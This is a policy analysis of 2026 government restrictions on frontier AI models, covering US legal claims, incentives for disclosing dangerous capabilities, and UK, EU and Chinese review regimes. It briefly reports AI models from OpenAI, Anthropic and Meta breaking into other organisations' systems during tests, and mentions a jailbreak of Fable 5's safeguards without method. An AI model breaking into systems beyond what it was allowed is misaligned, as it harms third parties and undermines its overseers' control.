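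OpenAI could have cited the letter that Anthropic had received two weeks earlier as evidence of a threat. Kessler's later remark that BIS has tools for companies that don't follow the pathway in the June order would help another developer even more. But the developer would also need to show that officials wanted to suppress speech, which isn't obviously the aim of a request to delay a model because of its hacking ability. Officials who credibly cite a security risk would probably win on that point. The claim would be much stronger if officials had asked a developer to change its model's political answers in return for approval.

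### Equal protection for a single company

The Constitution also protects a person or company that the government has singled out, even if the reason has nothing to do with race or any other group membership. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of a homeowner's land before it would connect her to the water supply, but asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue. Plaintiffs in such cases must show that officials intentionally treated them differently from others in a similar position and had no rational basis for it.

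This claim is probably one of the hardest for Anthropic to win, though it may seem the obvious one to bring. Courts usually require the cases being compared to be very similar. GPT-5.6 is a poor match for Fable 5 because it was unreleased and had no reported jailbreak. GPT-5.5 is a better match because it was already on sale and did as well in Anthropic's comparison tests. But the officials' reply is that GPT-5.5 was less capable than Mythos, and a court would probably accept that as rational without asking for proof, especially on a question of national security.

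The Supreme Court has also limited these claims where officials use discretion. In *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture* (2008), it barred public employees from bringing them, and gave the example of a police officer who can stop only one of many speeding drivers. The government would argue that export licensing involves similar discretion. Evidence that a rival got better treatment may therefore be more useful to a company in a retaliation case, where it can help show a motive.

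### Why companies comply anyway

Anthropic faced criminal and civil penalties if it ignored the letter, while OpenAI agreed to the White House's request even though it faced no known penalty for refusing. A request also gives a company less to challenge, because there is no order for a judge to set aside.

The length of the delay can't fully explain OpenAI's choice. GPT-5.6 reached general release after 13 days, and the controls on Fable 5 lasted 18. If refusing had risked an 18-day ban, the expected delay would have exceeded 13 days only if the chance of a ban was above about 72%. But Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed, so OpenAI did not know how long a ban might last. A forced withdrawal after launch would also have disrupted customers already using the model, as Anthropic's were.

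Litigation is slow by comparison, and a model might no longer matter by the time its developer won in court. Anthropic's case against the Pentagon, for example, is still unfinished. Temporary relief is uncertain too. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, it weighed one company's financial losses against the military's needs, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

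Negotiation got Fable 5 back much sooner, but Anthropic had to make concessions that a court win would not have required. But the company will need officials' cooperation again for its next model, as will every other developer that wants government contracts or early warning of a problem. Each company that settles also leaves the legal questions open, so the next one to receive a request has no clearer idea whether it could safely refuse.

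## Does a developer invite restriction by publicising its model's dangers?

In April 2026 Anthropic said a great deal about what Mythos Preview could do, and in June it became the only developer known to have received a binding order. Some critics think the warnings helped to bring on the order. The evidence for this is thin, but even if the critics are wrong about Anthropic, a developer that believes them has a reason to tell officials and the public less about what its models can do.

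### The Mythos Preview announcement

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, described Mythos Preview as better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company said the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most servers, to go from ordinary user access to full control of the machine.

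Anthropic had reported these examples to the software's maintainers, who fixed them before the announcement. For many unfixed flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the details. Anyone can use the hash later to check that Anthropic already had those details in April, but nobody can work out the flaw from the hash.

The company limited access because it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the model's most dangerous outputs. It gave the model to large firms such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in free use and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model first.

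Officials reacted the same day. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems against Mythos and similar models. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of bank chief executives at five. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, confirmed the meeting on television.

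The administration also wanted to use the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) linked the White House's talks with Dario Amodei on 17 April to its efforts to get wider access. Axios' *White House workshops plan to bring back Anthropic* (2026) reported that by the end of the month officials were drafting guidance to let agencies use Mythos despite the Pentagon's supply-chain designation.

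At the same time, The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reported that officials objected to Anthropic increasing the number of organisations with access from about 50 to about 120. They feared misuse, and a small group of unauthorised users had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. But officials also worried, as a customer would, that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many organisations without slowing down the government's own use, a concern that has little to do with the model's dangers.

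Anthropic eventually went further than that plan. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries would join, after several weeks of work with the US government and others. By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws. President Trump signed the executive order on pre-release review the same day, and CIO Dive credited the arrival of Mythos with changing the White House's mind about AI security. Anthropic's publicity therefore probably made review of the whole industry more likely. It is much harder to show that the publicity made officials stricter with Anthropic than with its rivals.

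### Epoch AI's review of the claims

Officials may have restricted a model because of its advertising if Anthropic exaggerated the dangers, but accurate warnings would have given them reason to worry no matter who issued them. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gathered the public evidence on 11 June, the day before the Commerce Department's letter. It distinguished finding flaws from writing exploits for known ones.

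For exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be much better. It said others had called the models equal because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5 and weaker than the one Anthropic's partners received, and because several of the older benchmarks were too easy to separate the two models.

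The evidence on finding flaws is more ambiguous. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 notable organisations were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. The security start-up AISLE claimed that some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than earlier tools.

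Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws was probably that it raised fewer false alarms and judged more accurately which flaws were serious, which could still save defenders a lot of work. Epoch AI also rejected the view that Anthropic's claims were all hype, because wide access to such a model would probably force everyone to patch software much faster. Anthropic was right about exploits, but nobody has yet established how much of the model's success in finding flaws came from its abilities and how much from the money spent on the search.

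### Warnings as a public duty

Anthropic's defenders think any responsible company that learns its model can find serious flaws in most of the world's computers should do what Anthropic did, and tell the people who can repair them and give them time to do it. The Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026) praised the company for withholding the model, briefing the government and helping to patch the flaws. Waiting would also have been risky. Anthropic expected many other developers to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and thought they might release them without adequate safeguards. AISI also found in its own tests that Mythos Preview was a step up from earlier models.

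A critic could accept all this and still ask why Anthropic made the danger public. Researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker in private first, and a public announcement lets attackers know what has become possible. The best answer is that too many people needed to know for any company to brief them all in confidence. Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. A hospital is also unlikely to hurry its updates if it has never heard of the danger. These reasons justify publicising the general danger, but not necessarily every impressive result.

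### Warnings as marketing, or as a bid for helpful rules

Six months before the Mythos announcement, David Sacks accused Anthropic of pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as quoted in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to a company's or an industry's own benefit. Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. As *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* (Kahn, 2026) explains, the theory is that Anthropic frightens the government into adopting strict rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which would shut out start-ups and open models.

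Developers also have an obvious commercial motive to publicise a model's dangers, because calling it too dangerous to release implies that it is extremely good. Project Glasswing's partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for Mythos Preview once their free credits ran out. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, Marcus quoted a sceptic who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and suspected Anthropic of "planting seeds in the hype garden".

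Epoch AI's results rebut the charge of empty hype but don't settle the question of motive, since an accurate warning can also sell a product. The regulatory capture theory has more specific problems. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found Sacks's attack "perplexing" because the company agreed with the administration in many areas. Amodei argued in August that many of the rules Anthropic had supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn added that restaurants and car makers face plenty of safety rules and still compete.

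Exemptions for small companies don't fully answer Sacks's point. They would not help a large rival with a smaller safety team, or a developer of powerful open models that can't monitor how they are used. Still, Anthropic itself received the first binding order, so if it was trying to capture its regulator, it did so badly. Its motive also matters less when the government can test the model itself than when officials have to rely on the company's own account.

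### Warnings that make the speaker an easy target

Other commentators accept that Anthropic meant what it said but think the company suffered for saying it. *Concerning macrostrategic implications of Fable 5 export*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Anthropic invited scrutiny by loudly publicising what Mythos could do. The blogger twmrg, in *The Munition in Every Press Release*, explained how this might work. Officials who want to use an untested legal power need to show that something is dangerous, and Anthropic had already described the danger for them. Even the digital-rights group EFF, which condemned the Pentagon's sanctions as retaliation, said the company had contributed to public anxiety about its models.

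On 2 June, for example, Anthropic wrote that it would need "highly robust safeguards" before it could offer Mythos-level abilities to everyone, and that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had built them yet. A week later it released Fable 5, its first Mythos-level model for the public. The company may have finished the safeguards or decided that blocking more requests was enough. But an official who heard on 11 June that Amazon had got past Fable 5's safeguards could have quoted the 2 June statement against Anthropic. As Rozenshtein noted, Amodei had also just called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, which made it awkward to object to the idea of a block.

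Sacks's shift in position supports this reading. In 2025 he accused Anthropic of fear-mongering. In June 2026, according to Rozenshtein, he said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He could defend both statements, since the first was about lobbying for state laws and the second about a particular model. But another developer might conclude that officials will dismiss its warnings when it asks for rules and believe them when seeking to restrict it.

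A Financial Times analysis, reported in Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026), found that 5 in every 1,000 words from Anthropic and Amodei in 2026 concerned risk, regulation or restrictions, against 0.6 for OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The gap is large, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's language provoked the government's restrictions. Anthropic spent much of the year fighting the Pentagon's designation and then the export controls, and it could hardly discuss either without using such words, so some of the count may reflect its response to the government's actions.

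Officials also had evidence that did not depend on Anthropic's publicity. Amazon had sent them its findings, and the NSA had used Mythos and reportedly checked the jailbreak. The later treatment of OpenAI also fits poorly with the theory that loud warnings draw restrictions. The White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 but is not known to have asked for limits on Astra, even though OpenAI had openly rated Astra "critical", as Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported.

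### The incentive to stay quiet

Rational Standard's *The Cobra Effect Comes for AI* argues that the June action showed the whole industry that transparency is a liability. For a given developer, that depends on what it would gain by disclosing, how much disclosure raises the chance of a restriction, and what might happen if it were caught hiding something.

Suppose a developer finds a dangerous ability in its model. If it discloses the ability, it gains a benefit B, such as trust from customers or help from officials, but has a chance d of a restriction that would cost it L. Its expected payoff is B − dL. If it stays silent, it has a smaller chance h of being restricted anyway, and a chance r of being caught and paying a penalty F. Its expected payoff is then −hL − rF. Disclosure is the better choice when B − dL is greater than −hL − rF, which rearranges to:

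B + rF > (d − h)L

The figures in the table are hypothetical and in millions of dollars. In all three cases, B is 50, F is 100, L is 500 and d is 0.20.

| Chance of being caught (r) | Chance of restriction if silent (h) | B + rF | (d − h)L | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 60 | 75 | Silence |
| 0.3 | 0.05 | 80 | 75 | Disclosure |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 60 | 50 | Disclosure |

In the first case, the developer does better by staying silent, by 75 to 60. Disclosure becomes the better choice once the chance of being caught passes 25%, and in the second case it is better by 80 to 75. In the third case, the chance of being caught stays the same, but the government gets better at finding dangerous models by itself. Silence then protects the developer less, and with r at 0.1, raising h from 5% to just over 8% is enough to make disclosure the better choice.

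Part of the gap between d and h is the review working as it should, since officials who learn about a real danger should be more likely to act on it. A developer can fairly complain only about any extra chance of restriction that comes from having spoken rather than from the danger itself. The formula also leaves out benefits to other people. If a warning gives hospitals time to fix their systems, most of the gain goes to the hospitals and their patients, so a company that considers only its own interests will sometimes stay silent when speaking would benefit everyone else.

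Economists have studied a similar problem in law enforcement. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), by Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, considers people who have done something harmful and can either confess or hope to escape notice. It shows that people will report themselves if everyone who confesses pays a sanction equal to, or just below, the one they could expect on average if they kept quiet. The rule deters harm as well as before, and the government saves the cost of investigating those who confess.

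In the first case in the table, a developer that stays silent has a 10% chance of being caught and penalised $100 million, so the average penalty for silence is $10 million. Disclosure costs the developer $75 million in expected restrictions and brings in $50 million of benefits, for a net cost of $25 million. By Kaplow and Shavell's reasoning, no developer would disclose at that cost. If the chance of being caught rises to 30%, the average penalty for silence rises to $30 million and disclosure becomes cheaper. The comparison is imperfect because a developer that builds a capable model has usually done nothing wrong. The penalty for silence may be mainly lost contracts and trust, which officials can't set as precisely as a fine.

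Officials can also infer danger from a developer's silence. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* explained why in 1981. Suppose three developers' models would score 2, 5 and 8 on a danger scale that everyone trusts. If all three say nothing, officials assume that each is average, a 5. The developer with the 2 publishes its score to avoid being treated as a 5. The average of the remaining two is now 6.5, so the developer with the 5 publishes too. Officials then know that the only silent developer has the 8. In the formula, h has risen to equal d, so hiding the danger no longer reduces the chance of a restriction.

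This chain of reasoning starts with the safest developer proving that its model is safe, which an AI developer often can't do. A hacking test shows only what a model did under one set of conditions, so danger is far easier to prove than safety. Officials also can't always tell whether a silent company is hiding a result or never ran the test. Silence about a frontier model is therefore suspicious, but less so than in Grossman's and Milgrom's simplest cases, and officials may give a silent developer the benefit of the doubt. Private testing by a government body narrows the gap between developers that publicise their models' dangers and those that don't, because officials then have their own results for both.

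### The December 2026 cryptography findings

A later case involving cryptography was a different kind of test, because the developers told the government long before they told the public. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI revealed that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said that the findings posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

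VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the private talks began in the summer and that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The administration then asked the companies to pause this work, partly for fear that China might steal it. It is unclear whether they all did. According to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026), the NSA also wanted any further research confined to a small team working closely with the agency. The Times also reported that the NSA made its request before rumours about broken ciphers began to spread online.

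Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, wrote on 8 December that the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause. The companies did not mention a request in their joint statement, but they endorsed the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. They would have had little reason to make that point if nobody had suggested slowing down, though they may only have been answering the press.

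If the reports are right, officials tried to restrict work that the developers had told the government about but had not publicised. That counts against the idea that publicity provokes officials, and it means a developer can't avoid restrictions just by keeping its warnings private. The government was also the first to raise the alarm in public. On 2 December the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems protecting sensitive information, but a statement it issued with two other federal bodies the same day found no immediate and widespread threat. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements. The companies spoke three days later and were calmer than the NSA.

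Anthropic had been much more open about cryptography in July. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used Mythos Preview to find an attack that seriously weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum scheme for digital signatures, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected systems in use, and no government is known to have objected to the publication. The obvious difference is that the December weaknesses were in cryptography people rely on, so officials seem to have responded more to the seriousness of the findings than to the publicity.

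The December case also shows disclosure working fairly well for the companies. The White House promoted their joint statement, and VandeHei reported that all three companies were pleased when the NSA published its warning and guidelines earlier than they had expected. In the formula, r was probably high. When two laboratories independently find the same kind of weakness, each has to expect the other to report it, and a company that had hidden its discovery would have looked very bad. Speaking also didn't make either laboratory stand out, as it did Anthropic in April.

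### Why these cases can't show that publicity caused restriction

Isolating the effect of publicity would require two equally dangerous models whose developers described them differently but otherwise behaved alike. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are the obvious pair, but Epoch AI found that they were not equally capable. In addition, the June order concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, not the model Anthropic had warned about in April. It followed a reported jailbreak, a disagreement over who had access and months of conflict with the Pentagon, any of which could explain the order even if the warnings had no effect.

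A developer with an unusually dangerous model has more to warn about, and officials have more reason to restrict the model, so warnings and restrictions would tend to appear together even if officials never read a company's announcements. The cryptography findings don't help to separate the effect of warnings from the effect of capability, because Anthropic and OpenAI both reported serious discoveries and apparently received the same request. The findings also involved research rather than a product release, so officials may have weighed them quite differently.

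Better evidence might be a government memo that relied on Anthropic's public warnings to justify a restriction but disregarded similar test results for a company that had said less about its model's risks. No such memo is publicly known.

Outsiders also see a biased sample of restrictions, because customers and reporters notice when the government restricts a famous model but would not know if officials privately held back a quiet developer's model. VandeHei reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He did not name the models or their developers, or explain whether the companies had any choice. If he is right, the lack of known restrictions on companies such as xAI and Meta is weaker evidence of lenient treatment than it seemed.

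## How do Britain, the European Union and China review models?

Of the three, only China requires developers to complete an official procedure before they offer a chatbot to the public, and that procedure mostly concerns what the chatbot says. The European Union sets duties for developers of the most powerful models and can restrict a dangerous model, but it doesn't approve models before launch. Britain tests models for hacking and other dangerous abilities, but no British law requires developers to cooperate.

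### Britain: testing by consent

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hailed a deal to vet companies' models before release, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*. Britain planned no law to back the deal and still has none. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the models that developers choose to give it and any whose weights it can download. It has no legal threshold for starting a review and no power to delay a release. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to block an online service under the Online Safety Act 2023, but that law deals with illegal and harmful content and would not apply to a model merely because it is good at hacking.

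A developer has nothing to appeal because AISI makes no binding decisions. A developer that dislikes AISI's results can dispute them in public or withhold its next model from AISI. AISI chooses which results to publish. It has been frank about its own accident in July, but outsiders have no list of the models it requested and didn't receive.

Britain has no written rules or enforcement records, so equal treatment depends largely on the companies. AISI tested Mythos 5 but did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. A developer that expects a bad result can refuse AISI access to its model, while a rival that grants access has its model's weaknesses published.

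On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on these matters, the "Manchester Compact", to be reached during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter that AISI's directors had sent him the day before, warning that nobody knows how to ensure that a model consistently does what its developers intend.

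The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing the risks. The public should be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The third guardrail comes closest to pre-release review, but the announcement doesn't specify whether the checks would come before launch, who would choose the experts or what would happen to a model that failed. AISI is to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to companies that want an independent evaluation.

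The government is putting this agreement ahead of a British AI law despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This is risky because, as Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, the plan needs both the United States and China. Both backed a much looser American framework as recently as September, according to The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026).

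### The European Union: written duties and a new enforcer

The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. It adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights as systemic risks. The American threshold, by comparison, covers only hacking.

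The Act presumes systemic risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model, a tenth of the figure in the 2023 Biden order. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights) for each token of training text. A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold if it were trained on 17 trillion tokens (about 1.02 × 10²⁵ operations) but not on 15 trillion (about 9 × 10²⁴), though the extra training would hardly make it more dangerous.

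A developer can at least do this calculation in advance, which it can't do with a classified American benchmark. Because the threshold can misclassify models, the Act also lets the Commission designate a model below it and lets a developer argue that a model above it is an exception.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, so officials may hear of it while it is still in training. The developer must then test the model, including by attacking its safeguards, and must reduce the risks, protect the weights from theft and report serious incidents. Most large developers follow a voluntary Code of Practice. Under the code, they give a safety report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, before they launch a model, but they don't have to wait for a reply.

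These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The main later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, concerned other parts of the Act. While it was still under negotiation, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained that it would postpone rules for "high-risk" AI systems to as late as December 2027 without directly affecting the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. The postponement was evidently adopted, since Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, gives December 2027 as the starting date for one of the duties for high-risk systems.

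The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require changes. If necessary, it can make the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves these powers for when talks are not enough. A developer has a right to be heard before the Commission decides against it, and can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase a fine. Anthropic had no comparable route when it received the American export letter in June.

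The AI Office's powers before a release are less clear. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office can evaluate models at that stage. But the Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and the first big enforcement case may depend on that exemption. The case concerns incidents in mid-2026 in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers told Euronews that the exemption puts testing outside the Office's powers. Officials could reply that the break-ins reveal a failure to assess risks, and that assessing them is a separate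 duty.

The European Commission is preparing formal investigations that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. In September, another spokesperson had said that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has not announced a restriction on any model.

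### Whether the EU's rules have produced equal treatment

The record covers only four months. The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said some developers had not received the security questions because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. That is a reasonable ground for treating companies differently, since officials don't need to request information they already have. But Virkkunen did not name the recipients, so outsiders cannot check whether the Commission applied that reason consistently.

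One of Meta's models also hacked a third party's system during a test, but reports of the Commission's questions about such incidents name only OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta may have answered informally, or the incident may not have affected anyone in Europe. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Meta is also the large developer that has not signed the Code of Practice. It must show compliance in another way, which makes its safety work harder to compare with its rivals'.

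Martino Lena objects in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that even developers who follow the Code partly set their own definitions of "safe" and decide for themselves when they have tested enough. Two developers could then satisfy the same article after doing very different amounts of work. In an open letter summarised by Uuk, signatories similarly complain that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results.

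The AI Office may not have enough people to do that for everyone. Soares reports that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 in its AI safety team, and that the Commission had asked for 38 more. The Office will have to choose its cases under foreign pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". No evidence has emerged that the threat has changed a decision under the AI Act, but nearly all the most important developers are American.

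### China: approval of services, and a debate about weights

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China but exempt research and internal use. A provider whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Officials examine the filing rather than simply recording it, and in practice a provider must complete the process before launching a public chatbot.

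A technical standard from 2024, since replaced by a similar national standard, shows what the assessment involves. It lists 31 risks, including subversion of state power, discrimination, copyright infringement and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample of 1,000 must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second limit stops a provider from passing with a model that refuses everything. The standard also limits harmful material in the training data, but none of these tests measures how well a model can write an exploit.

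Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down public services that have not filed, particularly if they have many users or produce illegal content. It also describes the criminal prosecution of the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic output. In April 2026, Tianjin authorities punished platforms for failing to label AI-generated content, and the CAC began a four-month national campaign against misuse of AI, according to *China AI News Digest*. These cases show that officials enforce content rules, but reveal little about whether they do so evenly. The CAC publishes lists of services that have completed the filing but no matching list of refusals, so outsiders can't compare the two. A company can in principle ask for an administrative review or sue, but no developer is publicly known to have overturned a refusal that way.

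Hogue-Spears argues that Beijing would have to add very little to this system to control a model as dangerous as Mythos (*China’s “Mythos moment” is coming. Its release gate is already built*). That is plausible for a chatbot on a Chinese company's own servers. It is less plausible for published weights, because the Interim Measures regulate services, and a company that posts a file on a foreign website isn't clearly offering a service to the Chinese public.

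Chinese scholars and officials discussed that gap for much of 2026. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, describe a three-tier plan that the law professor Chen Bing put to a Supreme People's Court roundtable in May. Developers would register ordinary open models. Frontier models would need a security assessment and face export controls. Developers would generally not publish the most sensitive models. Another scholar, Huang Li, proposed a ban on publishing the weights of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's proposal is much closer to the American concern than anything in the filing tests.

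By August none of this had become law. The Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai) to discuss limits on the most advanced models, according to a July Reuters report that Cheung and Wang cite. Moonshot AI, which they don't name among the companies at those meetings, published the full weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* says the heads of Chinese laboratories reported no government pressure to close their models. President Xi Jinping was urging developers to embrace open source, though The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also warned about AI in the same speech. New rules did arrive in July, but Zhao's *China's new AI rules* describes them as covering ethics, agents and human-like chatbots.

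### The three systems compared

| | Britain | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers that agree to testing | Developers that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with extra duties for systemic risk | Providers of generative AI services to the public in mainland China |
| What triggers review | An agreement with AISI, or published weights | More than 10²⁵ training operations, or designation by the Commission | Plans to launch a public service that could influence opinion |
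| Before release | Sometimes | The developer's own assessment; no official approval | Yes for hosted services; unclear for published weights |
| Power to block | None for AISI | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Refusal of a filing, suspension or takedown |
| What is published | Results that AISI selects | A list of systemic-risk models, which the Act requires; some summaries by developers | Services that have completed the filing |
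| How to contest a decision | No binding decision to contest | A hearing, then the EU's courts | Administrative review or a lawsuit, in principle |

A hosted model that hacks as well as Mythos 5 but reliably avoids forbidden political subjects could pass the Chinese filing tests without anyone measuring its hacking ability. In the EU, the computing power used to train it would probably bring it under the systemic-risk rules, and its developer would have to assess the danger itself and report on it. Britain's AISI would probably examine its hacking ability most closely, but only if the developer allowed it.

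### How one state's restrictions reach another

The American export letter of June 2026 applied to foreign governments' testers as well as ordinary users abroad. The exemptions granted two weeks later did not help those testers. An allied government could therefore have lost access to Mythos 5 just when it most wanted to know how dangerous the model was.

The EU waited longer. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, gained access to Mythos 5 three months after the first selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026) reported that Brussels had been negotiating for access, and that OpenAI had already given ENISA its latest models, including GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had begun releasing Astra only a week earlier.

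American controls can't fully explain the delay with Mythos 5, because they ended on 30 June and the Commission confirmed ENISA's access on 10 September. After the controls ended, Anthropic was still coordinating with the US government over access for international partners, so either may have contributed to the delay. Neither has explained it publicly.

A sharper conflict would arise if Washington sent another export letter, or if the unpublished American framework barred developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which Conner considers an open question. A developer could then receive a lawful demand from the AI Office for access to a model that it may not show to foreigners, and would have to risk either a European fine or an American penalty. The two laws avoided conflict in June only because the AI Office's powers had not yet taken effect.

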